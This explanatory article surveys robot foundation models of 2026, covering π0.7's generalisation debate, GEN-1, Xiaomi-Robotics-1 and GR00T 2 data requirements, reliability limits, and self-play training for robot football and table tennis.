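π0.7 could do some short tasks without any demonstrations of them, including pushing down the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker and wiping a pair of headphones. Longer jobs were harder. In Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company's own announcement, the robot's instruction was simply to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. After a few false starts it completed part of the task, but it did not finish.

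It did much better when a person gave it step-by-step instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air ...". Coaching also worked for emptying the air fryer and for toasting a bagel, which involved turning the oven's knob and fetching a plate from an overhead cupboard. The company's earlier models did very badly with the same kind of help because they could not follow the instructions well enough.

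The developers then used the recorded instructions to fine-tune a second network to generate π0.7's next instruction based on the scene. On five tasks, the two networks together did about as well as π0.7 with a live coach. Nobody had to steer the robot or record any new movements.

In these cases, π0.7 could make usable movements but could not choose the right one at each step. General-purpose language models, by contrast, tend to be able to work out the steps but not make the movements. Text contains many instructions for kitchen appliances, so a larger language model could probably do much of the coach's work, similar to how Astra improved on π0.5 by correcting it. But a coach can only use movements the robot can already make, as Carlotta Pavese's account of practical knowledge would suggest.

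π0.7 remains less reliable away from its training. Ai and colleagues report that it often succeeds more than 90% of the time at familiar tasks, but between 60% and 80% of the time at new tasks or at familiar tasks on a robot that has not done them before.

### New combinations or near-repetition

Physical Intelligence regards the air fryer task as an early example of *compositional generalisation*, which means combining skills from training in new ways. It compares this to a language model that can translate into French and write JSON, a data format, and can therefore put a French translation into JSON.

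Physical Intelligence wanted to know where π0.7 had learned what an air fryer was. After much searching, it found two episodes in its own data in which a robot in a home closed an air fryer, and some recordings from DROID, a public dataset made with a different robot arm. It considered all of these quite different from what its robot had done. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disagrees. In the DROID video, the arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is most of what π0.7 had to do with a sweet potato.

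Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say for certain which tasks are new to π0.7, because their dataset is so large that a related skill may appear under another label or as part of another task. They accept that the model may mostly be "remixing" what it has seen, but argue that compositional generalisation consists of such remixing, and that this makes little practical difference to the user.

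To predict what a robot model will be able to do next, we need to know whether it can recombine the skills it has learned or needs a close precedent for the whole task, though this may matter less to someone who only wants one task done. If a model could chain any of 50 skills into sequences of four, it would have 50⁴, or 6.25 million, possible sequences. Most would be pointless, but the useful ones would still far outnumber the tasks that anyone had recorded. A model that needs a close precedent can do only about as many tasks as its dataset contains. A planner could give the first kind of model new goals with little extra work, while developers of the second kind would have to keep collecting data.

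The air fryer task is weak evidence that the model can freely combine skills, because a close precedent exists. Shirt folding is better evidence, because the company knew which tasks it had recorded on the UR5e, and the technique that worked on that robot differed from the one in the folding demonstrations.

Another test required π0.7 to reverse a task from its training data. In training, robots always moved food from the fridge to the microwave, but the test instruction was to move it from the microwave to the fridge. Every part of the task was familiar, but a model that followed the closest training example would have moved the food in the wrong direction. π0.7 did much better than its predecessors, although it needed subgoal images.

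Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, describes a demonstration of GEN-1.5, a robot model that the company Generalist released in August 2026. Researchers taught a robot to sweep toy blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot laid the banana sideways against the table and swept with it. When they gave the robot a dustpan, it stopped sweeping, pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl.

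GEN-1.5 had not been taught to use either the dustpan or the banana for this task. But it learned from recordings of people handling things, and its predecessor had used more than 500,000 hours of data. Recordings on that scale could easily include someone using a dustpan, but are much less likely to include someone sweeping with a banana. Using the banana is therefore more impressive, even though using the dustpan required a bigger change of plan.

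GEN-1.5 can also attempt a task after a person demonstrates it once, for 3 to 12 seconds, with a pair of hand-held grippers. The model's parameters do not change. As Li points out, such a short demonstration cannot teach a robot to grasp things or control contact. It can only indicate which of the robot's abilities to use. Generalist itself compares the demonstration to reminding the model of something it can almost do already.

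In one experiment relevant to the dispute, Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the fifth of the robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth. On short tasks with no demonstrations, the version without the varied data did substantially worse. This shows that varied data matters, but it is consistent with both accounts, because a more varied dataset supplies more parts to combine and also more chances of a near-match.

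To separate the two explanations, the developers could delete every episode in which a robot or a person puts something into an air fryer or a similar appliance, then train the model again. They would find these episodes by searching the recordings rather than the labels. As a control, they would train another model after deleting the same number of episodes at random. If the first model could still load the sweet potato with coaching, it would have to be combining more general skills, such as opening drawers and picking up vegetables. If only the control succeeded, the bottle in the DROID video would look much more important.

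Before collecting any data, researchers could also choose which pairings of skill and object to leave out. With ten skills and ten types of object, for instance, they could record 80 of the 100 pairings and test the model on the other 20. A model that combines skills freely should do nearly as well on the omitted pairings as on the recorded ones. If it depends on similar examples, its success rate should fall as the omitted pairings become less like the recorded ones. The shirt-folding test covers one such omitted pairing, and testing a few dozen would be far more convincing.

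### What the pretrained backbone contributes

To measure how much π0.7 gains from text and images, its developers could train the same network on the same robot data, starting from random parameters instead of Gemma's. They could also freeze Gemma's parameters and train only the action expert, which would show whether Gemma's knowledge can guide movement without further training. Ai and colleagues report neither comparison, so the size of the gain is unknown.

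As a compromise, the developers train the backbone on robot data but prevent the action expert's errors from altering it, an arrangement they call *knowledge insulation*. The backbone instead learns by predicting actions written as a sequence of symbols, much as a language model predicts words. This gives it a steadier training signal than the action expert's errors would.

In other tests, π0.7 and its predecessors all succeeded with plain instructions such as to pick up the spoon, but π0.7 did much better when told to pick up the object "I would use to eat soup". The earlier models' backbones had also learned from text and images, so they presumably contained the fact that people eat soup with spoons. If so, the earlier models had the knowledge but could not reliably use it to control the arm, and better training on robot data made it usable.

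Subgoal images further improved the results on these instructions and were critical to moving food from the microwave to the fridge. The model that generates them had learned from images and video on the web, so it could generate images of food going into a fridge even though the robot demonstrations never showed this. This is probably a benefit of general pretraining, but the experiment does not isolate it, because an image is also a more precise instruction than a sentence, and the image model had learned from some of the robot data.

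In the experiment that left out a fifth of the data, both versions started from the same pretrained backbone, and it did not make up for the loss of varied robot experience. This suggests a limit to how far pretraining can replace such experience. But the backbone had four billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a better one might have compensated for more.

General-purpose models have since provided some support for that idea. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) call the success of such models at controlling robots perhaps the most surprising recent development in the field. Playground measured no progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, the year in which π0.7 appeared. Over the next three months, the leading system's odds of success rose 21-fold, during a period of rapid progress that Playground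 credits to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. These models differ so much from a VLA in size and method that the comparison cannot show how much their training on text contributed, but it does make it hard to argue that general pretraining is of little use to a robot.

### Dream-1 and learning from video

Video is another possible starting point, and it shows much that writers leave out, such as how quickly a towel slides off a table. A *world action model* jointly predicts how a scene will change and which robot movements will cause that change. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes one called DreamZero, built from a video-generating network with 14 billion parameters. In tests on real robots, it generalised to new tasks and surroundings more than twice as well as leading VLAs. Showing it 10 to 20 minutes of video of people or other robots,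 without the matching robot commands, gave a relative improvement of more than 42% on unseen tasks.

Such a model can predict the future without generating full images of it. NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* describes a system that takes an instruction and a view of the scene, predicts a compressed representation of the intended change, and computes the robot's commands from it. This saves time, which matters because the robot has to keep moving. DreamZero updates its commands about seven times a second.

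DreamZero could adapt to a new robot with 30 minutes of data from it. Its creators then founded Dream Labs, whose first product is meant to work without any data from the new robot. According to Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), a customer can connect a two-armed robot to the company's model, Dream-1, over the internet and start giving it tasks, with prices starting at $3 an hour.

Dream-1 can work with so many robots partly because it does not have to handle much of what distinguishes one arm from another. 吕 (2026) explains in *机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子* that the model receives pictures from a camera on the head and one on each wrist, and outputs where each gripper should go and whether it should open or close. Software on the customer's side then works out the joint angles for the particular arm. RACAS, the system that drove three very different robots from short lists of actions,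 divided the work in a similar way.

Dream Labs' launch material includes clips of Dream-1 controlling 27 simulated robots that it had not trained on, and real robots including the PR2, a research robot from 18 years ago. At partners' sites, it stacked cups in Singapore, folded a box in South Korea and pulled a tissue from its packet in Shenzhen. In the company's laboratory, it put an egg into the empty space in a carton and a straw into the neck of a bottle.

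These clips show that Dream-1 can do such tasks, but not how often it succeeds. The company says it hand-picked the simulated runs. In its published evaluation, Dream-1 scored an average of 59% per task, and each attempt cost about a sixteenth as much as one by Google's Gemini 4 Argon. 吕 cautions that a benchmark score is not a success rate in a real home or factory, and does not show that the robot could work unsupervised.

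Dream Labs also describes the tasks as unseen, but this is hard to verify, as it was with the air fryer. Folding shirts, stacking cubes and putting fruit on plates are standard exercises in robotics, and a large training set may contain something very similar. The variety of robots is stronger evidence of generalisation than the variety of tasks, because it is much easier to establish that the training data includes nothing from a PR2 than that it includes no folded shirts.

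吕 also describes several limits. Dream-1 is mainly for pairs of arms with simple two-fingered grippers, and does not cover walking, driving around, hands with several fingers or whole-body control. It specifies where the gripper should go but does not plan the arm's complete path, so it can fail when an obstacle is in the way, a joint reaches the end of its range, or an arm is built very differently from those it learned on. For robots and tasks that Dream-1 cannot handle unaided, Dream Labs sells fine-tuning, in which the customer sends a few demonstrations and receives a customised model.

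## Hours of practice a robot model needs for a new task

When a general robot model fails at a new task, its developers can usually improve it by fine-tuning it on recordings of that task. Published figures for three models from 2026 cover both the *pretraining* that all of a model's tasks share and the extra data that each new task required. The extra data ranges from less than three minutes to several hours of recordings. The companies tested their models in very different ways, so the figures need explanation before they can be compared.

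### One hour of robot data for GEN-1

Generalist released GEN-1 in April 2026, four months before GEN-1.5, the model that swept up blocks with a banana. It pretrained GEN-1 on more than half a million hours of recordings of people, with no robot data. They wore low-cost recording devices on their hands while doing ordinary work in homes, warehouses and factories.

Li reports that Generalist trained about 99% of GEN-1's parameters from scratch, rather than starting with a model already trained on text and pictures from the internet. Very little of GEN-1's world model therefore comes from text, and almost everything it has learned about cardboard comes from recordings of people handling things.

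Generalist then fine-tuned the model with about an hour of robot data per task. Because the pretraining included no robots, that hour had to adapt the model to the robot's body as well as to the task. Generalist's *GEN-1* (2026) gives success rates for three tasks:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
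| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

GEN-0 is the company's previous model, from November 2025, and the "no pretraining" column shows a version of GEN-0 that learned the task from scratch. The first two columns give the best evidence for the value of pretraining, because they compare versions of the same model. The difference between GEN-0 and GEN-1 is harder to interpret, because GEN-1 had more data as well as new training methods, reinforcement learning, and changes to how the model runs on the robot. Generalist does not specify whether the hour of robot data includes the attempts the robot made during reinforcement learning.

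Generalist also doesn't say how many attempts each 99% success rate is based on. It does report consecutive successes: 86 folded T-shirts, 100 packed phones, 200 folded boxes, more than 200 serviced vacuum cleaners and 1,800 packed blocks. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time has about a 13% chance of completing 200 attempts without a failure, and practically no chance of completing 1,800. So the robot must be far more reliable than 99% at packing blocks. For the other tasks, the runs are consistent with a rate of around 99%, but they would be weaker evidence if the company picked its best run from several.

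Some tasks did not reach 99%, and Generalist acknowledges that others would need even higher rates to be useful.

### Ten and forty hours for Xiaomi-Robotics-1

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA that the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi built from Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's model trained on text and images. Xiaomi pretrained the VLA on more than 100,000 hours of recordings from people who carried hand-held grippers with cameras around homes, shops, offices and factories. Another AI model described what changed in each short clip and labelled the whole collection in about two weeks.

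A second shared stage used about 10,000 hours, mostly from real robots. It taught the model to control robot arms instead of hand-held grippers, and to follow instructions as people phrase them. In the first stage, the model had learned from descriptions of what happened ("the gripper moves the cup to the shelf"), but a user is more likely to say "put the cup on the shelf".

Guo and colleagues then chose four tasks that were absent from the company's own robot data: packing a phone and its manual into a box, loading a washing machine, refilling a printer with paper, and packing five named objects. They fine-tuned the model on 36 hours of data for all four tasks together, and separately on 144 hours. They fine-tuned π0.5, Physical Intelligence's earlier model, on the same tasks for comparison. Each model had ten attempts per task, and Xiaomi (2026) gives the success rates:

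| Task | Xiaomi, under 10 hours per task | π0.5, under 10 hours | Xiaomi, under 40 hours per task | π0.5, under 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a phone | 70% | 30% | 80% | 40% |
| Refilling a printer | 70% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Loading laundry | 80% | 40% | 100% | 50% |
| Packing a box | 80% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 75% | 40% | 85% | 53% |

The hours are averages, and the printer task slightly exceeded ten hours in the smaller dataset.

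Guo and colleagues also scored partial progress. In the laundry task, the robot earned 20 points each for opening the door, bringing the basket, moving the clothes, taking the basket away and closing the door. On this measure the model averaged 90% with the smaller dataset, so in many of its failures it fell short near the end of a task or missed only one step.

With the smaller dataset, Xiaomi's model succeeded in 30 of 40 attempts and π0.5 in 16, a large enough difference to show that Xiaomi's model was better. But ten attempts per task are too few to measure the effect of four times as much data. The increase from 30 successes to 34 could easily be luck, and so could the decline from seven to six on the printer task. Seven successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

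The tests differ too much for these figures to show that GEN-1 learns ten times as fast as Xiaomi's model. Folding the same kind of box at a fixed workstation is a much more uniform job than driving up to a washing machine, opening it and filling it. Packing a phone is the only task in both tests, and even there each company used its own phones, boxes and robots.

### A few minutes for GEN-1.5 and GR00T 2

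By August, Generalist was reporting that GEN-1.5 succeeded in an average of 59% of attempts at ten new tasks after a single demonstration and without fine-tuning. Fokin (2026), in *Робот сообразил использовать банан вместо щетки*, reports that the tasks included opening zips and taking banknotes out of a wallet. Five minutes of data, or about 50 demonstrations, raised the average to 83%. In another test, adjusting the model's parameters once, using one minute of data, produced a success rate of 66.5%.

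According to Li, ten of these adjustments changed the model's parameters by less than 0.15% overall, while earlier models had needed hundreds of adjustments to learn a task. Such small changes fit Generalist's comparison of a demonstration to a reminder. Generalist describes the tasks as simple and short in *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*.

NVIDIA's GR00T 2, which followed in November, is a world action model like DreamZero. 易 (2026), in *英伟达发布GR00T 2机器人基础模型*, gives its pretraining data as about 403,000 hours of first-person video of people, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with hand-held grippers, and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. NVIDIA tested it on 50 tasks that the robot had not done before:

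| Demonstrations per task | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| One | 71% |
| Five | 95% |

Five demonstrations took less than three minutes to record, and the fine-tuning took about half an hour on one high-end consumer graphics card. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) also reports that without demonstrations the robot completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once, so it must have averaged a success rate of about 50% on those 40 and failed every attempt at the other ten. Its average of 95% after five demonstrations means that it also learned nearly all of those ten, so the demonstrations taught it new tasks as well as making it more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes complete.

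NVIDIA also tried demonstrations that involved no robot. One robot learned a chemistry task, lining a funnel with filter paper and wetting the paper, after seeing only people do it, and succeeded 65% of the time. A robot arm assembled a toy truck in 60% of attempts after learning from demonstrations with a hand-held gripper. In both cases the developers still needed general data on how that robot moves, but they did not have to steer it through the task.

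Handling filter paper is a small part of the laboratory craft that Collins studied. The model learned it from a recording of someone doing it, as the novices in the biology trial learned from YouTube. It performed well enough to be interesting, but it still needed supervision.

Taken together, the figures for the three main models are as follows:

| | GEN-1 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | GR00T 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
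| Recordings of people | Over 500,000 hours | Over 100,000 hours | About 413,000 hours |
| Shared robot data | None | Most of about 10,000 hours | 23,500 hours |
| Data for each new task | About 1 hour | Under 10 hours on average | Under 3 minutes |
| Average success | 99% on 3 tasks | 75% on 4 tasks | 95% on 50 tasks |
| Compared with | 19% without pretraining | 40% for π0.5 | 40% without demonstrations |

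### What more pretraining buys

In the most informative experiment on pretraining, Guo and colleagues pretrained separate models on different fractions of about 20,000 of their hours and gave every model the same second stage of training. Each model then had to put away shoes, pack a bag, organise a table and tidy a sofa. The second stage had included these tasks, but the rooms and objects were new, and nobody fine-tuned the models for them.

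With no pretraining on hand-held grippers, the model succeeded 26% of the time. About 2,500 hours of it doubled that to 53%, 10,000 hours brought it to 69%, and all 20,000 to 75%. Success was still rising at the end, but much more slowly, with the last 10,000 hours adding six percentage points compared with 27 from the first 2,500.

The model that scored 26% started from Qwen3-VL, which had already learned from large amounts of text and images, and it had the same robot training as the others. It never succeeded at putting away shoes, while the model with 20,000 hours of pretraining on recordings of hands at work succeeded 75% of the time. General knowledge of shoes and cupboards, plus a modest amount of robot data, was not enough for this task, and the recordings supplied much of what was missing. Physical Intelligence found something similar in its "Robot Olympics" of December 2025, a set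 of awkward chores such as turning a sock inside out and washing a greasy pan. Its robot model learned many of them with fine-tuning, but a vision-language model without the robot pretraining failed.

Qwen3-VL's knowledge may still have helped. To measure how much, the researchers would have to train a network with random starting parameters on the same recordings. Generalist trained almost everything from scratch, which suggests that physical recordings can eventually replace most of that knowledge, at least for folding boxes.

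Larger models also did better. With all 20,000 hours, the smallest of three model sizes succeeded 61% of the time, the middle size 75% and the largest 79%. The conclusion in the title of The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models when training robots* seems right over the range that Xiaomi tested. Generalist found that size matters more among small models. According to Li, its models with one billion parameters soon stopped improving as data increased, while models with seven billion or more applied what they learned to new tasks. The two findings are compatible if more recordings help only when a model is big enough to learn from them.

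NVIDIA reported that increasing first-person human video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours more than doubled average task completion for an earlier model, GR00T N1.7. According to 易, NVIDIA also found that more human video raised GR00T 2's average progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%. Progress gives credit for unfinished attempts, so these figures are not success rates and aren't comparable to the 95%.

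More pretraining can also reduce the data needed for each task. In some of Generalist's tests, GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task data and a tenth of the fine-tuning steps. Collecting enough data for that pretraining makes sense for a company that wants a robot to do thousands of jobs, but not for a factory that wants it to do one. Ding Yan, a robotics executive whom Li quotes, estimated that a competitor would need about 1,000 people for most of a year to collect 270,000 hours, roughly what Generalist had in November 2025. That is only 270 hours per person, which suggests that much of a collector's working day doesn't produce usable data.

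### The last few per cent

A robot with a 90% success rate can still fail often enough to need someone standing next to it. ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* (2026) reports on a three-hour trial in which a humanoid fitted nuts on a car production line. The robot used an earlier Xiaomi VLA and a second model that adjusted its grip by touch, and it kept up with the line's 76-second cycle. At that pace, it would have made about 140 attempts and failed at around 14 of them, or about one failure every 13 minutes.

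Demonstrations are an inefficient way to remove the remaining failures, because those failures mostly come from unusual situations. If a box-folding demonstration takes 30 seconds, an hour contains 120 of them. If one such situation, such as two sheets of cardboard stuck together, comes up once in 200 attempts, the hour has a 45% chance of including at least one example. Almost all of a second hour would be ordinary folds that the robot can already do.

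Long tasks make this worse. A robot that gets each of five steps right 90% of the time completes the whole task only 59% of the time. To complete it 99% of the time, it has to get each step right about 99.8% of the time. In many learning problems, errors fall roughly as a power of the amount of data. If failures fell with the square root of the data, halving them would take four times as much data, and going from 10% to 1% would take a hundred times as much. Xiaomi's fourfold increase reduced failures from 10 in 40 to 6 in 40, close to the 5 that the square root would predict, although 40 attempts are too few to confirm the relationship.

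Measuring high reliability also takes many attempts. To show with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99% of the time, researchers need about 300 attempts without a failure. Xiaomi's ten attempts per task were too few to distinguish a 99% success rate from a 90% one.

A robot can improve by practising on its own, because its attempts lead it into the situations it handles badly. Skilled human operators rarely drop a shirt, so their demonstrations contain few examples of picking one up again. Physical Intelligence used this idea in π\*0.6 (November 2025), the method behind the specialists that π0.7 later learned from. The robot attempts a task, and a person takes over when it is about to fail. A second network estimates how close the robot is to finishing, which lets the developers label each action as better or worse than expected. The policy then learns from both good and bad attempts,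 as π0.7 does. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number of tasks the robot finished per hour and roughly halved its failures.

Practice also lets a robot work faster than the people it learned from, which a policy trained only to imitate them would be unlikely to do. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier models, and Generalist says the model can work faster than the people in its demonstrations.

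NVIDIA improved reliability without giving the robot arms more practice. Working alone, GR00T 2 assembled three kinds of toy, succeeding in 71 to 84 of 100 attempts at each. With a general reasoning model to check its progress and deal with dropped parts, it succeeded in 97 or 98. This gain is plausible because a robot that succeeds 80% of the time and can always recover for a second try will succeed 96% of the time, or 99% with a third try. The reasoning model only has to detect that a part is on the floor and have the robot pick it up, which takes little motor skill.

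A language model's general knowledge can replace some of the task data that is hardest to collect, but only when the robot can undo its mistakes, which it can't do after cracking an egg.

### What video of people leaves out

Recordings of people are cheaper than teleoperation mainly because they don't tie up a robot. A speaker at the 2025 AI Engineer conference pointed out that a robot can supply at most 24 hours of demonstrations per day, and less in practice because both robots and operators need breaks. Even at 24 hours a day, one robot would take 57 years to match GEN-1's half a million hours. People with hand-held grippers can also record in a thousand different kitchens, whereas teleoperators tend to record the same tasks in the same rooms.

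Such recordings show which objects people pick up, where they hold them, in what order they do things, and how cloth or cardboard responds. But to learn from plain video, a model has to connect images of a hand with commands for a gripper. Recording with a hand-held gripper makes this easier because it is already the right shape and its position is easy to track. Software such as NVIDIA's EgoHand model can also reconstruct the hand's motion from the video. GR00T 2 avoids part of the problem by learning to predict what the camera will see next, which it can do from clips with or without commands.

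The humanoid maker 1X uses a system that generates a video of its robot doing a task, then works out which movements would produce that video. After training on 900 hours of first-person human video, the underlying model had learned how people generally handle objects, but it still struggled to generate video of 1X's own robot handling them. A person's arm has different proportions from the robot's, bends in different places and ends in five fingers, so a grasp comfortable for a person may be impossible for the robot.

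Force is a more basic omission. To lift a glass of mass m between two fingers, each finger must press with a force of at least mg/(2μ), where μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and glass. For a 500-gram glass, that is about 5 newtons when μ is 0.5, and about 12 if the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.2. The two grips look the same on video because the fingers are in the same places and glass hardly bends. The difference is visible only when the glass slips or breaks, which seldom happens.

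A person holding a glass feels how hard to squeeze, but neither text nor video records it. Hand-held grippers do not automatically solve the problem, because the person feels the contact through the handle while the camera records only the movement. Teleoperation captures the robot's own motions, but Generalist notes that operators usually get no feedback about force, which makes them slow and hesitant. Xiaomi's factory robot needed its separate touch-based model because this information about force was missing. 易 lists touch and control of contact force among the problems that still take a lot of engineering after general training.

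This may also explain why a small amount of robot data is so effective. An hour on the real robot supplies the few quantities that half a million hours of watching people cannot, such as how the gripper closes, how far the arm bends under load and how much the fingers slip. Those quantities are largely the same for every task with that robot, so part of the hour GEN-1 spent on its first task may have been training that also applies to other tasks.

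### The data gap and the meaning of "new"

Many roboticists think that these datasets are still far too small. Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that robots face a "100,000-year data gap", a figure based on how long a person would take to read the text used to train a large language model. GEN-1's recordings amount to 57 years and GR00T 2's to about 50. Goldberg doubts that video or simulation will close the gap soon. He would rather use conventional engineering to make robots useful now, and let them collect data while they work.

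The comparison may exaggerate how much data robots need. Language models learn law, chemistry and several dozen languages from their text, and a robot that clears tables needs none of that. A six-year-old has been awake for less than 30,000 hours, a small fraction of GEN-1's total, and can use a spoon, climb a tree and perhaps ride a bicycle. What the hours contain may matter more than how many there are, since the child spent all of them in their own body, with a sense of touch and the freedom to try things.

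A stronger reason for doubt is that the tasks in all these tests were new to the robots but not necessarily to the models. Guo and colleagues made sure that their four tasks were absent from Xiaomi's own robot data, but they do not say the same about the 100,000 hours of recordings from hand-held grippers, which may well include someone loading a washing machine. NVIDIA chose tasks that its robot had not done before, but people may have done them in the 403,000 hours of video. GEN-1 learned from people doing millions of activities, and folding a cardboard box is a common one.

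Commenting on GEN-1.5 in Li's article, Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA, thinks that whether one demonstration is enough depends on how far the task is from the pretraining data. If the zips and jars in the test closely resemble ones the model has seen, learning from one example is a different achievement from learning an unfamiliar task that way. The dispute over π0.7 and the air fryer was about the same problem. The Decoder remarks that Xiaomi's emphasis on ever more data makes the problem harder to resolve.

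The three minutes for GR00T 2 and the hour for GEN-1 are best read as the practice time needed for everyday handling of ordinary objects. Results from Xiaomi's model suggest that success falls on less familiar tasks. On the simulated kitchen tasks of the RoboCasa365 benchmark, it succeeded 80.2% of the time at single skills it had trained on and 57.1% at familiar combinations, but only 32.1% at new combinations. That was still several times better than most earlier models, some of which scored below 3%.

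Another approach uses no robot data for the new task. Xiaomi's model, trained on 100,000 hours of specialised recordings, had the highest average score on the RoboDojo benchmark in July, at 20.07 out of 100. 易 reports that Claude Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model, scored 64.9 in November, more than double GPT-6 Astra's 29.8, at least in a simulator that gave it time to compute its actions. In an NVIDIA study of another simulated benchmark, Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds to choose each action, while the light version of GR00T 2 takes about 124 milliseconds on a computer that fits inside the robot.

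## Robot football and table tennis as real-time skills

A robot folding a shirt can stop while its software works out the next step. In table tennis and football the ball keeps moving, so the right movement made a tenth of a second late will miss. Even so, robots improved very quickly at both sports in 2026, mostly by practising in simulation.

### The time available for a decision

*Ankle proprioception during lateral cutting and stroke performance*, a study of adolescent table-tennis players, used a practice machine that can send balls at 4 to 12 metres per second. Ignoring air resistance and the bounce, a ball at 12 metres per second crosses the 2.74-metre table in 228 milliseconds. A fast camera system needs about 10 milliseconds to locate the ball. If the arm then needs 100 milliseconds to bring the racket into place, 118 milliseconds are left for deciding. For a hard shot at 20 metres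 per second, only 27 milliseconds are left. The language models in Anthropic's robotics study took at least ten times as long to produce one command as the slower ball takes to cross the table.

By this arithmetic, people are also too slow. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) compares a total delay of 20.2 milliseconds in the company's table-tennis robot with about 230 milliseconds in elite players. The human delay is slightly longer than the ball's entire flight. Good players cope by standing back from the table and by watching the opponent's swing so that they can start moving before the opponent hits the ball.

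A table-tennis robot has very little time to watch the ball before it must choose a stroke. In *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested waits of zero, one and three control steps, each 20 milliseconds long. They chose one step because the robot could not estimate the ball's speed accurately with no wait, and it reacted too late to the faster balls with three.

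### 140 years of football

Skild AI, an American start-up, introduced S1 in August 2026 as a general robot model that can copy a task from one video of a person doing it. The company had pretrained S1 on human video, glove recordings, simulation and teleoperation. Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) describes how the company then used S1 as the starting point for a robot footballer.

Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports that S1's training began with drills in kicking and in dribbling at different speeds and in different directions. Each drill had its own reward and a human movement as a reference. Such references can come from motion capture. Boston Dynamics' *Can Football Teach a Robot to Move* explains that the company worked with a football player to record a trick kick, then trained its Atlas robot in simulation to imitate the movement with its own body.

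The drills matter because a beginner almost never scores. If goals were the only reward from the start, a robot that fell over at its first step would get no reward whatever it tried, so it would have nothing to learn from.

In the next stage, goals became the only objective. S1 played against recent versions of itself (*self-play*), so its opponents improved whenever it did, which kept the matches informative. The result of a match between equals carries one bit of information, while a match that one side wins 99% of the time carries only about 0.08 bits on average. Skild reports that S1 learned to dribble past a defender, shield the ball, tackle and get up after a fall, with no separate reward for any of these. *Skild AI teaches S1 robot to play soccer* (Takahashi, 2026) reports some passing in early games with four players.

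S1 accumulated more than 140 years of simulated play. Some of that may have gone on basics, since Skild says the player could barely walk in its first few simulated months, though that is odd if the dribbling drills came first. The company then put the policy on a real Unitree G1, the same type of humanoid that no language model could get to stand up in Anthropic's tests, and filmed it playing against a person.

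Skild gives no scores or win rates, so it is hard to tell how well the robot plays. The company acknowledges that robots in existing football cups still play far below human level. Humanoids Daily adds that the published material omits the elapsed training time, the amount of compute and the number of parallel matches. Skild has left the details of how it got the policy to work on real hardware for a later instalment.

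We also don't know how much S1's earlier training helped. Google DeepMind had already used reinforcement learning to teach miniature humanoids one-on-one football without starting from a general robot model. The robots in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recovered from falls, anticipated the ball's movement and blocked shots. To measure the effect of the pretraining, Skild would have to train a network from scratch on the same drills and matches.

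Skild expects self-play to take robots well beyond human ability, and cites AlphaGo Zero, which beat its predecessor at Go by 100 games to 0 after three days of playing itself. Go is a much easier case, though, because a few rules describe the game completely, so a computer can simulate it exactly. Simulated football only approximates the real game, and a robot can learn tricks in simulation that fail on a real pitch.

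### DeepMind's amateur

D'Ambrosio and colleagues published how they got their policies to work outside the simulator, on an industrial arm mounted on rails. They first recorded 40 minutes of people playing each other and 480 throws from a ball machine, then extracted the position, speed and spin of about 2,600 balls. They trained the policies in simulation to return these balls. People then played against the real robot, and the team added their shots to the collection and resumed training. Seven rounds over three months, with more than 50 opponents, produced 14,200 rally balls.

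An earlier project instead picked each ball's speed and direction independently within realistic ranges, which produced many balls that nobody would hit. The recorded balls worked much better. To allow for errors in the simulator, the team also randomly varied friction, bounce and sensor delay during training, so that no policy could depend on one exact value.

The finished robot played 29 people and won 13 matches. It beat every beginner and 55% of the intermediate players, but none of the advanced ones. It could not serve, so its opponents always did, and neither side could win a point on the serve alone.

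The better players took about one game to find the robot's weaknesses. It always won the first game against beginners and intermediate players, but some of them then discovered that it struggled with *underspin*, the backward rotation that tends to make a ball drop off the racket into the net. Players who mentioned underspin in their comments on the second and third games were significantly more likely to have won. The robot returned only half of the balls with moderate underspin and none with a lot of it. Fewer than one in ten rally balls in its training data had underspin, so more practice might well have helped with those shots, but not with balls that landed close to the net, which the arm could not reach, or with very low ones, because a fixed limit in the software kept the racket away from the table.

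### Ace against the professionals

Sony's robot Ace has a purpose-built arm with eight joints. Nine ordinary cameras and three event-based sensors, which respond only when something in view changes, track the ball 200 times a second and measure its spin. This equipment, which a human player could not carry, accounts for part of Ace's advantage in reaction time.

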